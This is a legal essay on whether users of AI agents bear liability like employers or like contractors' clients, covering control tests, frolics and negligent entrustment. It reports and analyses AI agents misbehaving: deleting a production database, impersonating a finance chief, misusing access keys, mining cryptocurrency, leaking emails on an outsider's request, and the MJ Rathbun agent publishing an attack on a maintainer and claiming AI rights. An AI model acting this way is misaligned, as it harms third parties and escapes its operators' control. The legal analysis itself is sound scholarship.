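The supplier that waived the $900 fee lost the money whether or not the user wanted the AI agent to lie. It may be able to recover the fee without proving whose choice the email was, because the law sometimes makes one person pay for what another chose. The bakery owner had to pay the injured cyclist for this reason. The owner would normally have owed nothing if an independent courier had run the red light.

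An AI agent is legally neither an employee nor a contractor, so a court can only ask which it resembles more. If it is more like an employee, the user would generally have to pay for harm it causes on the job, however careful the user had been. If it is more like a contractor, the user would usually owe nothing unless the user had also done something wrong.

### Why employers pay and clients usually don't

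Under the legal rule of *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the superior answer", an employer has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. In *What's the Gig?*, an article about people who find work through apps such as Uber, Russell (2026) gives two reasons for the rule. Many workers couldn't afford to compensate someone they had badly injured, while employers are more likely to have money or insurance. Employers also have power over how their staff behave, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to use it.

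Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, adds that making employers pay for their employees' carelessness affects how much risky work they take on. A bakery that paid only for its own carelessness would not have to pay for crashes once it had trained its drivers well. If it has to pay whenever a careless driver crashes, it also has a reason to drop delivery rounds that earn less than the crashes cost.

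These reasons are weaker when a householder hires a plumber. The householder probably couldn't tell the plumber how to join pipes safely. The plumber runs a business and can include the cost of insurance in the price. If the plumber floods the flat below, the neighbour can sue the plumber, so there is less need to make the householder pay.

Vicarious liability also requires the worker to have done something wrong. If the bakery's driver was careful and the cyclist swerved into the van, the bakery is not liable. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so a court that treated one like an employee would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable.

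### The control test

Courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by who may direct how the work is done. Section 220 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, published in 1958, lists ten factors for them to weigh.

| Factor | Suggests an employee | Suggests a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the details, under the agreement | The hirer may dictate them | The worker decides them |
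| Whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business | No | Yes |
| How people in the area usually arrange such work | Under the hirer's direction | By a specialist without supervision |
| Skill required | Little | A lot |
| Who supplies the tools and the place of work | The hirer | The worker |
| Length of the engagement | Long or open-ended | One job |
| Method of payment | By time | By the job |
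| Whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business | Yes | No |
| What the parties believe they have agreed to | Employment | Something else |
| Whether the hirer is in business | Yes | No |

No single factor necessarily decides whether a worker is an employee or a contractor, though control usually matters most. A driver who takes the bakery's van out every morning for a weekly wage is plainly an employee, while a courier who owns a van, serves twenty shops and charges by the parcel is plainly a contractor. Many workers fall in between, such as a surgeon whose hospital pays a salary and supplies the operating theatre but can't tell the surgeon how to cut.

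Under Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third), a worker is an employee if the principal directs how the work is done or has the right to. A principal who has that right but never checks on the worker is therefore still an employer.

A company can try to give up that right in its contracts. Russell describes *Bongiovi v. Pulla* (2024), a New York case about a crash involving an Uber driver. Uber's agreement stated that the company had no right to direct or control drivers, who could turn down rides and work for its competitors. The court found that Uber had only incidental control and wasn't vicariously liable.

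English courts began with a similar test. *Ready Mixed Concrete* (1968) concerned whether a company owed national insurance contributions for a man who delivered its concrete. The judge held that an employee agrees to provide his own work for pay and accepts enough control by the employer, and that the other terms of the contract must be consistent with employment. The driver had promised to follow the company's orders and wore its uniform. But he was buying his own lorry, could send a substitute driver, and could make a profit or a loss, so the judge ruled that he was a contractor.

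The UK Supreme Court has since changed what control means for vicarious liability. In the *Christian Brothers* case (2012), it held that a religious order could be liable for abuse by its members at a school because their relationship with the order was close enough to employment, even though they had no employment contract with it. Lord Phillips observed that many employees have skills that nobody else at the company could direct, so control now means that the employer can direct what they do, rather than how they do it.

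*Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) set a limit on vicarious liability. Barclays had sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations, and 126 people alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. Barclays told the doctor what it wanted to know and supplied the form. But he had other patients, received a fee for each report and could refuse the work. The court held that he was in business on his own account and that the bank was not vicariously liable.

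An AI agent is hard to call a contractor under the English approach, because the user directs what it does and it has no business of its own. But the company that supplies the agent does have a business, and a court might say the user had hired that company.

### Tests made for wages

The same person can be an employee under one law and a contractor under another. Russell notes that whether a company must pay for an app driver's crash is a separate question from whether it owes the driver employment benefits. Wage law protects the worker, while vicarious liability mostly protects strangers the worker might injure.

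California's *ABC test*, which its Supreme Court adopted in *Dynamex* (2018), belongs to wage law. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer proves that:

- (A) the worker is free from the hirer's control, both under the contract and in practice;
- (B) the work is outside the hirer's usual business; and
- (C) the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

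A presumption that workers are employees unless they run a trade of their own would always classify an AI agent as an employee, because software can't run a trade. That classification would not help much in deciding who should pay an injured stranger. The presumption exists to stop companies from avoiding the minimum wage by calling their staff contractors, a purpose that doesn't apply to an AI agent because it doesn't need a wage.

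The US Labor Department has changed its test for telling employees from contractors several times, most recently in 2026. It proposed a new rule on 27 February and announced the final version on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026). The rule gives most weight to control over the work and to the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. It is due to take effect on 22 January 2027, though the National Law Review's *Rethinking the 1099* (2026) points out that courts don't have to defer to it and that states have their own tests.

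The Department of Labor's independent contractor rule interprets three federal statutes, which cover wages, family and medical leave, and seasonal farm work. Seyfarth Shaw's *DOL Finalizes Independent Contractor Regulation Under The FLSA, FMLA, And MSPA* (2026) mentions new guidance on artificial intelligence, but the rule as a whole is about whether a human worker depends economically on a business. The rule doesn't determine who pays for harm an AI agent causes.

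The Labor Department's rule differs from section 7.07 on one point. Higher Ed Dive's *DOL flips independent contractor switch back with new final rule* reports that it gives more weight to what the worker and the business actually do than to what their contract would allow. This makes sense for wages, because a freedom that exists only in the contract doesn't help a worker. But someone hit by a van the worker was driving has more reason to care whether the company had the power to prevent the crash.

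### One coding agent in three settings

Suppose a small company that sells booking software has an AI agent repair its website. The repair exposes a customer's card details, and a thief uses them to spend $3,000. Suppose also that a human programmer would be liable to the customer for the same mistake. The table shows how the main factors apply to three ways the company might have run the AI agent.

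| Factor | Company approves each step | Company approves only the plan | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the company actually uses | Employee | Mixed | Contractor |
| Control the company has the right to use | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Skill required | Contractor | Contractor | Contractor |
| Tools and place of work | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Part of the company's regular business | Employee | Employee | Employee |
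| Distinct business of the worker's own | Employee | Employee | Employee |

The evidence from tools is mixed because the company supplies the files, the accounts and usually the computer, while the deployer supplies the harness and access to the model. The last row is weak evidence, since no software has a business of its own. Most of the remaining factors are hard to apply. For example, it would be odd to ask whether the AI agent believes it has taken a job.

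Only the first row changes between settings. If a right to control is enough, as section 7.07 provides, the company resembles an employer in all three settings, because even under full autonomy it could have switched the approvals back on or written rules for handling card details. If a court looked only at the control the company used, the company would resemble an employer when it approved each step and much more a client when it let the AI agent run overnight.

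A defender of the contractor comparison can reply that clients have some power to intervene too. A householder can tell a builder to stop, inspect the work or suggest changes. The Restatement (Second) of Torts says in its commentary on section 414 that these general rights don't amount to keeping control over how a contractor works. So the stop button in a coding tool isn't enough to make the user an employer. But the company in this example could also have dictated every command, and a builder could treat a householder's attempt to do that as a breach of contract.

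The company's power has limits in practice. The AI agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in. A bakery owner also can't stop a driver who is about to run a red light. The right to control is useful mainly beforehand, when the employer or user can set rules and decide which jobs to hand over. An AI agent may break those rules, but some employees break rules too, and their employers still have to pay for the harm.

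The other factors depend on who the user is. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a family holiday isn't in business, and booking travel isn't their trade. They can approve each step, just as the software company can, but the overall case for treating them as an employer is weaker.

### The case for the contractor

Yao argues that a user who sets only the goal resembles a contractor's client. Yao starts from Bratman's idea that people fill in a large plan with smaller ones. When two people carry out a plan together, their smaller plans have to be compatible. If they are painting a house, one can't plan to paint it red while the other plans to paint it blue.

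Yao applies this to the control test. An employer's plan can cover how the employee does the work, while a client's plan covers only the result, and the contractor forms a separate plan for reaching it. Heyneman's plan for Davos covered only getting a speaking slot or some meetings. He didn't choose whom the AI agent would contact, what it would offer them or what terms it would accept. In Yao's view, Heyneman's liability should depend on whether he controlled or knowingly approved those means.

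An AI agent has no commitments of its own, and Yao doesn't claim that it really shares a plan with anyone. But it adjusts to feedback and keeps track of the task, so people come to treat it as a partner and check its work less. The theory helps find the step at which the agent stopped following anything the user had planned.

If the means were harmful, Yao would move liability to the developer or deployer, whom Yao compares to someone who gives a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. In the Davos case, the product could have had a spending cap or asked Heyneman to confirm the sponsorship.

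Yao's account of the user's plan is convincing, but the legal argument has two problems. First, it relies on how much control the user exercised, although under section 7.07 a right to control would be enough. Heyneman could presumably have given detailed instructions on whom to contact and what to offer. Second, even if the user is like a client, it doesn't follow that the developer should pay. When a plumber floods a flat, the neighbour sues the plumber, and the company that made the wrench pays only if the wrench or its warnings were defective. Yao therefore needs a separate argument that the AI agent's design was defective or that its developer was careless.

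One could instead treat the deployer as the contractor and the AI agent as its equipment, which would give an injured person a company to sue. But a contractor such as a plumber agrees to do a particular job and decides how to do it. A deployer typically provides a tool, leaves the user to decide what to do with it, and may know nothing about the job until something goes wrong.

### The case for a liable principal

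Lior would treat AI systems as agents whose human principals are vicariously liable for them, much as employers are for their staff. An AI system can't pay damages, so Lior compares it to a human agent who has no money. Someone else has to pay, and it should be someone who can insure against the harm or act to prevent it.

On this account, the principal is whoever is best able to monitor, supervise and guide the system. Lior gives the example of a security robot that runs over an infant while patrolling a shopping mall's car park. If the mall owns the robot, chooses its route and can watch it remotely, the mall is probably the principal. If the programmer also knew about a fault and failed to update the software, the mall and the programmer are both principals, and the injured family can claim the full amount from either.

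Lior expects courts to hold designers or manufacturers liable more often while a technology is new, and owners and operators more often as it becomes common. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Lior keeps this approach and rejects the idea that AI needs an entirely new body of tort law.

The strongest point in Lior's favour is that an AI system acts only for the people who use or run it, while a human worker can take other jobs and answers for what they do there. Lior uses this to explain why the principal should be liable, and it is also a good reason not to call the system a contractor. A courier is independent of the bakery because the courier has a business, and an AI agent has nothing comparable.

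The test of greatest capacity is harder to apply to a coding agent than to a security robot. The user can choose the task and block particular commands, the deployer can change what every user's AI agent does by default, and the developer can retrain the model, so each has the greatest capacity over something different. Lior opposes naming the liable party in advance by statute, arguing that control varies too much between cases. Without such a statute, an injured customer may have to sue several companies to find out which of them was the principal. Lior would let the customer recover in full from any principal, which helps, but only after a court has identified one.

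### The case against employer liability

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that employer liability doesn't fit AI agents, even if the provider takes the employer's place. The law of agency assumes one principal and one agent, but several companies and the user all shape what an AI agent does.

Human workers sometimes have two bosses as well, and the law can hold both responsible. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate supplied by one firm was working under another's supervision when he damaged a sprinkler system and flooded a factory. The English Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable because both were entitled to control how he worked, and it split the cost equally between them. But people from both firms were working beside him and could see what he was doing. The user of an AI agent often can't tell which company's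 instruction led to a mistake, so this part of the objection is stronger.

Cheong and colleagues also point out that liability can't deter an AI agent, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. This is a good objection to suing the AI agent itself, but a much weaker one to employer liability, which can work by giving the employer a reason to prevent harm. A company that must pay for an AI agent's mistakes can choose a better agent, restrict its access or stop using it for risky jobs.

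The remaining objection is that courts decide which acts count as part of the job partly by looking for personal motives, which an AI agent doesn't have. This problem matters most when the agent departs from its task.

Cheong and colleagues agree with Lior more than their conclusion suggests. They accept that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, but they doubt that courts can identify that party with a test made for human employees. They seem right about the test as it stands. The ten factors give a clear result for bakery drivers, but the result for a coding agent depends almost entirely on which of two meanings of control the court uses.

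### A contractor whom nobody can sue

The law can excuse a plumber's client partly because the neighbour has a claim against the plumber. If a court excused the booking company in the same way, the customer who lost $3,000 couldn't sue the AI agent. The customer would need a claim against the developer or deployer, and might not have one if the product was well designed and the mistake was rare.

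This is a serious objection to applying the contractor rule alone. Yao concedes that deciding who is responsible doesn't guarantee that victims get paid, and that compulsory insurance or a compensation fund may be a better way to ensure they do. Insurers have begun selling policies for harm caused by AI. Lior thinks insurers can also encourage care through their terms, as car insurers do by charging reckless drivers more.

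Insurance can partly replace liability, as it does in app-based driving. Many US states require cover for crashes during a ride, so a passenger may receive money even if Uber isn't the driver's employer. Russell considers this insurance inadequate. Uber's cover is $100,000 or $1 million, depending on whether the driver has accepted a ride, and even $1 million may not pay for a catastrophic injury. Companies that don't risk their own assets also have less reason to buy good cover, and some are lobbying states to require less.

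The objection gives a better reason to make businesses pay than to make individuals pay, so it doesn't show that every user should count as an employer. The booking company can insure against a data leak and spread the cost over its customers, while someone who asked for a cheap flight probably has no such policy and no customers.

### Users who look away

Suppose two companies use the same AI agent. One approves every step after reading the prompt carefully, and the other lets the agent run unattended. Over a year, the agent causes one $3,000 loss at the first company and five at the second.

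| What counts as control | Careful company pays | Company that looks away pays |
|---|---|---|
| Control it actually used | $3,000 | $0 |
| Control it had the right to use | $3,000 | $15,000 |

If only actual control counts, the careful company pays because it was careful. It could save $3,000 by switching off its approval prompts, though its AI agent would then do more harm to other people. Russell describes a similar incentive for companies to rely on app workers, since the company is protected when these workers injure someone because they are independent.

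Yao's partial answer is that a user who knowingly turns on an autonomous mode after a clear warning has chosen to give up some control, and a court could count that choice against them. But Yao mainly discusses the choice as a reason to increase the user's share of the fault or as a defence against the user's own claim. The customer whose card details leaked would still have to prove that the company was careless, which is often harder than proving that it had an employee. Whether handing over the task was itself careless is a separate question.

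Counting the right to control removes the incentive not to watch the agent, because both companies have the same right and the one with more accidents pays more. But this reading also covers almost every user, including a person who carefully watched the AI agent book a holiday and had no idea it was doing anything wrong. The right to control seems the better test for businesses. The other factors in section 220 give courts principled grounds for not treating private users as employers, because a private user isn't in business and the task is usually short.

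### Duties a client can't hand over

Clients sometimes have to pay for a contractor's wrongs. One reason is that some duties are *non-delegable*, meaning that a client can hire a contractor to do the work but remains liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver's brakes failed because a garage had overhauled them carelessly three months earlier. She had no reason to know anything was wrong. The state's Supreme Court still held her liable to the person she hit, because drivers have a non-delegable duty to keep their brakes in working order. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), where a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The school's duty to care for its pupils during lessons covered what the contractors did.

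A user who has a non-delegable duty gains nothing by comparing an AI agent to a contractor. If the law gives a clinic a non-delegable duty to keep its patients' records secure, the clinic is responsible for a leak whether an employee, an outside firm or an AI agent caused it. It is harder to work out which duties are non-delegable, because legislatures and courts have built up the list piecemeal.

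The other main exception is for dangerous work. In *Bower v Peate* (1876), a man hired a contractor to demolish and rebuild his house. The contractor had promised to support the house next door but didn't do it properly, and it was damaged. The owner was liable because the work was bound to endanger the neighbour's house without precautions, and hiring a contractor didn't relieve him of his duty to see that they were taken.

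The exception applies only when the danger comes from the work itself. Demolishing a wall next to an occupied house is dangerous even if the builder is excellent. Cutting a cloud bill isn't dangerous in this sense, even if the AI agent might do something strange along the way, such as posing as the finance chief. The exception would fit much better if a user had an AI agent run the valves in a chemical plant. A user who gives safe work to an unsafe AI agent may be liable for choosing it badly, but that requires proof of the user's own fault.

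### Control as evidence of authorship

A ruling that a user is vicariously liable is no evidence that the user chose what the AI agent did, just as the bakery owner's liability didn't make the driver's choice the owner's. The right to control the work is weak evidence, because it shows only that the user could have made the choice. The bakery owner could have decided the driver's route every morning, but an owner who never mentioned routes didn't choose them. Control the user actually exercised is much better evidence. A user who told the AI agent which file to edit chose that edit, even if the law calls the agent a contractor.

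In the cloud-bill example, the user could have directed how the AI agent resized the two servers (choice 2) and could have told it not to use the other team's access key (choice 4). A court that relied on the right to control would therefore give the same answer for both choices about whether the AI agent resembled an employee, even though the user had authorised only the resizing.

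## When the AI agent departs from the task

An employer doesn't have to pay for all the harm an employee causes. If a bakery's driver finishes the morning deliveries, takes the van to the beach and hits a parked car, the bakery will probably owe nothing, although it could have ordered the driver to bring the van straight back. So a court that treats the user of an AI agent as an employer still has to ask whether the agent was doing the job when it caused the harm.

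### Detours and frolics

The usual words for this come from an English case of 1834. A cart knocked down a man crossing a street in the City of London. Its owner said that the cart had no business being there and that his servant might have gone out of his way to see a friend. The judge, Baron Parke, said that a master is liable for a servant who strays while on the master's business, but not for one "going on a frolic of his own". Case Judgments' *Joel v Morison (1834)* reports that the master had to pay because the servant had only taken a detour.

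A 1922 New York case is an example of a frolic. A driver was supposed to return a truck to a garage on the west side of Manhattan. According to LexPlug's *Fiocco v. Carver*, he instead went to the east side to see his mother, came across a neighbourhood carnival and drove a crowd of boys around the district. An eleven-year-old was hurt at the truck after the driver stopped to talk to a friend. The employers were not liable. The driver would count as back on the job only when the frolic was completely over and his main purpose was again his employers' business.

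Most departures are less dramatic than this. According to *Boehmer v. Norton* (1946), a court can decide the clear cases itself but should leave those in between to a jury.

### How courts decide that a worker has left the job

Under section 7.07(2) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Arizona's Supreme Court used a very similar test in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012). It held that the employer was not liable when an employee working away from home injured a motorcyclist while driving back from dinner.

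Some courts have found this too narrow. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of a floating dry dock, and part of the dock sank. He can't have thought he was helping the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court still held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew aboard a ship in dock. The government would not have been liable if he had set fire to the bar where he drank.

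The House of Lords reasoned differently in *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001). The warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys in his care. The abuse served none of his employer's purposes, but the court held the employer liable because the abuse was closely connected with the warden's job of looking after the boys.

Motive still matters in England. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had leaked the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues. His job had given him the data, but the company was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

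### Yao's "computational frolic"

Yao says an AI agent is on a "computational frolic" when it replaces the user's goal with its own, rather than pursuing the user's goal by unauthorised means. In Yao's view, any vicarious liability the user had then ends completely, and the developer becomes liable for a defective design.

This claim matters only when someone other than the user is hurt. Yao's main example, the companion chatbot, doesn't really test it, because the user is the victim and nobody would make them pay.

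The frolic rule also fits awkwardly with Yao's comparison of users to a contractor's clients, who generally aren't vicariously liable in the first place. The rule would matter only for users who resemble employers, as businesses arguably do.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its cloud bill, and the agent starts using the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. The extra load crashes a customer's website. Mining raises the bill, and no chain of steps connects it to the request, so the agent has substituted a different goal. On Yao's view, the customer has no claim against the company as the agent's employer.

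That leaves the customer worse off than an ordinary frolic would, because the customer would have a claim only against the developer, whereas the injured boy in New York could at least sue the driver.

### Whether an AI agent has purposes of its own

Parke's phrase was "a frolic of *his own*", and it is disputed whether an AI agent has anything of its own to pursue. Cheong and colleagues point out that human agents betray their principals for bribes, commissions or convenience, while AI agents have no self-interest. But a worker can have a purpose without standing to gain from it. A charity's bookkeeper who secretly sends its money to a different charity is on a frolic. An AI agent arguably has a purpose in a thin sense if it keeps working toward the same result and finds another route when something blocks the first.

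If an AI agent instead has no purposes at all, the result depends on which version of the rule a judge starts from.

| Rule | What it requires | Result if an AI agent has no purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Parke's, in 1834 | A frolic needs a purpose of the servant's own | Nothing the agent does is a frolic |
| Restatement (Second), section 228 | Work within the job needs some purpose to serve the employer | Nothing the agent does is within the job |
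| Restatement (Third), section 7.07(2) | A departure needs an independent course of conduct and no intention to serve the employer | Everything depends on what counts as "independent" |

The wording of section 228 appears in Open Casebook's *XVI. Vicarious Liability*. For human workers, the three rules usually give the same result, since someone who isn't working for the employer is normally doing something for themselves. For software without purposes, the first rule makes the user liable for everything it does and the second makes the user liable for nothing. Neither rule is a sensible way to decide who pays for the crashed website.

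One solution is for a judge to infer the purpose from the run log, by asking what the steps were leading towards, instead of looking for it in the machine. Yao's questions take roughly this approach. It works well enough for sorting cases, but it leaves out the reason for not holding the employer liable, which is that a human on a frolic has taken over responsibility for what happens next. An AI agent can't take over that responsibility.

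The other repair is to replace the test of purpose with one of foreseeable risk, as the court did with the drunken sailor. This seems the better basis for liability because it depends on the risks the employer's activity creates for other people, not on the worker's state of mind. It also covers cases where the purpose is an outsider's. Cheong and colleagues cite a case, documented by Shapira and colleagues in 2026, in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. The agents had no motive, but anyone who gives an AI agent a full inbox and lets strangers write to it risks this kind of disclosure.

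If courts adopt the risk test, Yao's claim does not hold in general. A substituted goal would end the user's liability only when the substitution was outside the risks of the user's activity. The company whose servers mined cryptocurrency might well have to pay if the court described the risk broadly, as misuse of the servers rather than as mining. A court could also decide that drifting from the task is more characteristic of the developer's business than of the user's activity, especially if the user is a private person booking a holiday.

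### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun, run by an AI agent on the OpenClaw software, submitted a pull request that would make some of the code faster. Shambaugh closed the request. Willison (2026) noted that the AI agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

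In his series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it.

The AI agent listed its steps in another post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him but closed the agent's pull request for a 36% one. It then wrote a "scathing" post, published it and linked to it from the closed pull request. These steps can be checked because the commands left traces on GitHub. The agent's talk of a "counterattack" is no better evidence of its motive than the PocketOS "confession".

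The person running the AI agent came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before it went out. One clause, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", reads as an admission, but the denials on either side suggest that a "not" is missing.

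Shambaugh personally estimates a 75% chance that the AI agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it. His best evidence is the activity record, which shows the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This pattern makes a human author unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a message from the operator during those eight hours, and nobody has published a full run log.

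### The brief, the writing and the publication

If the operator's account is true, the three stages come out differently.

The operator chose the agent's brief, which was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. The brief left the choice of project open, so picking Matplotlib fell within it, but Matplotlib's policy forbade contributions with no human involved, and the operator had no power to waive that policy.

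Yao treats the writing of the attack as drift towards a substituted goal, but on Yao's own test it looks more like an unauthorised means to the operator's goal. The operator wanted fixes accepted, a maintainer had refused one, and shaming him was a way to get it accepted. The operator had also told the AI agent to document its dealings on GitHub, so some post about the refusal was part of the job. The best evidence for a new goal is the list of next steps in *Two Hours of War*, which includes building "a case for AI contributor rights", something nobody had asked for.

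Publication without review is the stage that was most clearly the operator's choice. The operator set up the blog to read about the work there instead of receiving messages, so posts were meant to appear before anyone had checked them. When the AI agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Yao would reply, correctly, that permission to post freely isn't permission to publish false accusations, but the operator did decide that posts would go out unreviewed.

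### What the operator's standing instructions contained

OpenClaw gives each AI agent a file called SOUL.md, which describes its personality and goes into its prompt. The operator's version described the AI agent as a "scientific programming God". The agent was to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech, push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it, and work things out for itself before asking. The only real rule was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and "everything else is fair game".

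The file doesn't name Shambaugh or order an attack on anyone, and the one rule arguably forbids it. So the file doesn't make the attack the operator's choice, but it does make a public quarrel much easier to foresee. An employer who gave a new press officer these instructions and told them not to check before posting would have little reason to be surprised by a quarrel.

It matters who wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw's default file includes advice to have opinions and be resourceful before asking, along with an invitation for the AI agent to edit the file. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added. Shambaugh thinks the misspellings in some lines point to a human, while other lines read like a model's work. If the AI agent added "Don't stand down", the operator didn't specify it, but may still have been careless in letting an agent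 that could rewrite its own instructions control an account that could publish.

If a court treated the operator as an employer, all of the tests would probably place the attack within the job. The attack served the aim of getting code accepted, quarrels were a characteristic risk of this setup, and the blog was part of the work. The operator would then be liable for an attack they hadn't chosen, if it was defamatory, which no court appears to have decided.

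The operator's later conduct is less excusable. After learning of the bad reaction, the operator told the AI agent only that it "should act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack. The operator could have switched it off or taken the post down, even if, as the AI agent argued in a comment, an operator can't discipline it as a boss disciplines a subordinate. Once the operator knew what the post contained, leaving it online was their own choice.

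### Choices 4 and 6 of the cloud bill

Switching off another team's server (choice 4) and posing as the finance chief (choice 6) were both wrongful ways of saving the user's company money. An employee did something similar in *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), when a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The bus company had given its drivers printed cards forbidding them to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he had done it to win passengers for the company.

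Choice 4 is similar. Suppose the server belonged to a separate business, so that there was an outsider to compensate. Switching it off cut the bill by $250 a month, and switching off machines was the kind of thing the job involved. A human employee who did this would be acting within the scope of employment, even though company rules forbade using the key.

Choice 6 is harder to classify. Under Yao's questions, the email could count as pursuing a substituted goal, because it served an aim that the AI agent had added. The only test under Section 7.07(2) is whether the act served *any* purpose of the employer, and avoiding a $900 fee surely did. The Restatement's answer seems fairer to the supplier, because the company kept the supplier's $900.

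The company has more arguments under the older American rules. *Kasner v. Gage* quotes commentary from the Restatement (Second) on employees who commit wrongs while competing for their employer's business. The employer is liable if the wrong was for its benefit and wasn't "an extraordinary or outrageous method". Impersonating an executive might be such a method. The Mississippi Supreme Court (2021), which follows the same Restatement, looks at the act itself and gives little weight to a possible indirect benefit to the employer. Companies don't hire assistants to impersonate the finance chief, though dealing with suppliers over fees is ordinary office work.

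None of this makes either choice the user's, because the user in the cloud-bill case had not specified, authorised or knowingly accepted either one. The bus company benefited from its driver's aggression and had to pay for it, but it had told him in print not to do it. Almost any goal, especially saving money, can be advanced by acts that the person who set it would refuse.

When an agent pursues a goal other than the user's, that is better evidence about who authored its choices than about who is liable for the results. If the company never wanted to mine cryptocurrency, it is hard to see how a step towards mining could have been its choice, unless someone there had ordered that step. But a customer whose website crashed may still have a good claim against the company.

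## Whether handing over the task was itself careless

The customer whose website crashed could also argue that the company was careless to give that AI agent that job with that much access. This claim is about the company's own choice to delegate, so the customer doesn't have to show that anyone there chose to mine cryptocurrency. The claim also doesn't depend on whether the AI agent resembles an employee or had strayed from its task.

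A claim that the user was careless in handing over the task may succeed where vicarious liability fails. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that goes online to buy party supplies and, while doing so, defrauds a stranger over something unrelated. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a great stretch to call the fraud part of the job. But if the user knew that the same agent had cheated someone the week before, the stranger could argue that the user should never have used it again.

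These are claims in negligence, so the injured person has to show that the user owed them a duty of care, broke it and caused the harm. The duty can be hard to show because, as Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents*, using an AI agent does not by itself create a general duty of care. Doctors owe a duty to their patients and drivers to other people on the road, and everyone must take reasonable care when their conduct risks physical harm to others. But AI agents mostly cause people to lose money or data, and courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

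### A loaded gun in 1816

In *Dixon v Bell*, an English case of 1816, Bell kept a loaded gun at his lodgings because of robberies nearby. He sent his servant, a girl of thirteen or fourteen, to fetch it, and asked the landlord to take out the priming, the small amount of powder that sets off the main charge. The landlord did so and told the girl. She later pointed the gun in play at Dixon's son, who was eight or nine, and pulled the trigger. The boy lost his right eye and two teeth, and Dixon won £100 in damages from Bell.

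Nobody suggested that Bell had chosen to shoot the boy. Bell asked for a new trial, arguing that he had taken every precaution anyone could expect. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, thought it a hard case but held him liable, because he could have made the gun safe by having it fired off or unloaded.

Users of AI agents can make Bell's mistake. Telling an agent to "be careful with anything important" while leaving it able to delete every disk is a bit like taking out the priming but leaving the gun loaded. An accident is less likely but still possible. Giving the agent an access key that can read files but not delete them is closer to unloading the gun.

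The comparison is limited because courts are especially strict about firearms. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Macmillan described the care that *Dixon v Bell* requires as "amounting in effect to insurance against risk". Few tasks that people give AI agents are as dangerous as handling a firearm, so a court would usually expect only ordinary care.

### Negligent entrustment today

Lawyers call Bell's kind of carelessness *negligent entrustment*. Penn State's *Negligent Entrustment* traces the modern American rule to two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under section 308, it is negligent to let someone use a thing you control if you know or should know that they are likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm with it. Section 390 covers supplying a chattel (a movable object, such as a car) to someone you know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously because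 of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise".

"Should know" is more demanding than "reason to know" because it may require a person to find out a fact. A person has reason to know a fact only if information they already have would lead a sensible person to infer it. A user who never looked into an AI agent's record therefore has a better defence under section 390, which uses "reason to know", than under section 308, which uses "should know".

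Missouri's courts combine the two sections into four elements, which Justia's *Cindy Lockhart, et al vs. Susan Carlyle* lists:

1. The person who received the thing was incompetent because of age, inexperience, habitual recklessness or something similar.
2. The person who handed it over knew or had reason to know this.
3. There was an entrustment of a chattel.
4. The carelessness of the person who handed it over combined with the other person's conduct to cause the injury.

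Most of the cases are about cars. Kansas Courts' *Martell v Driscoll et al* defines an incompetent driver as one who can't drive with ordinary care because of age, experience, physical or mental condition, or known habits of recklessness. An Illinois decision in the Caselaw Access Project adds that a car isn't dangerous in itself but may become so when an unskilled person drives it. An AI agent's competence also depends on the job. An agent that summarises documents reliably may be a poor choice to run a company's servers.

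### What the user hands over

Entrustment normally involves a thing and a person who uses it, but an AI agent is both the thing and its operator. One could say that the developer entrusts the agent to the user, but then any carelessness in the entrustment would be the developer's, not the user's. Ramakrishnan considers such a case, in which a developer gives a powerful private model to someone who evidently lacks the competence to use it safely.

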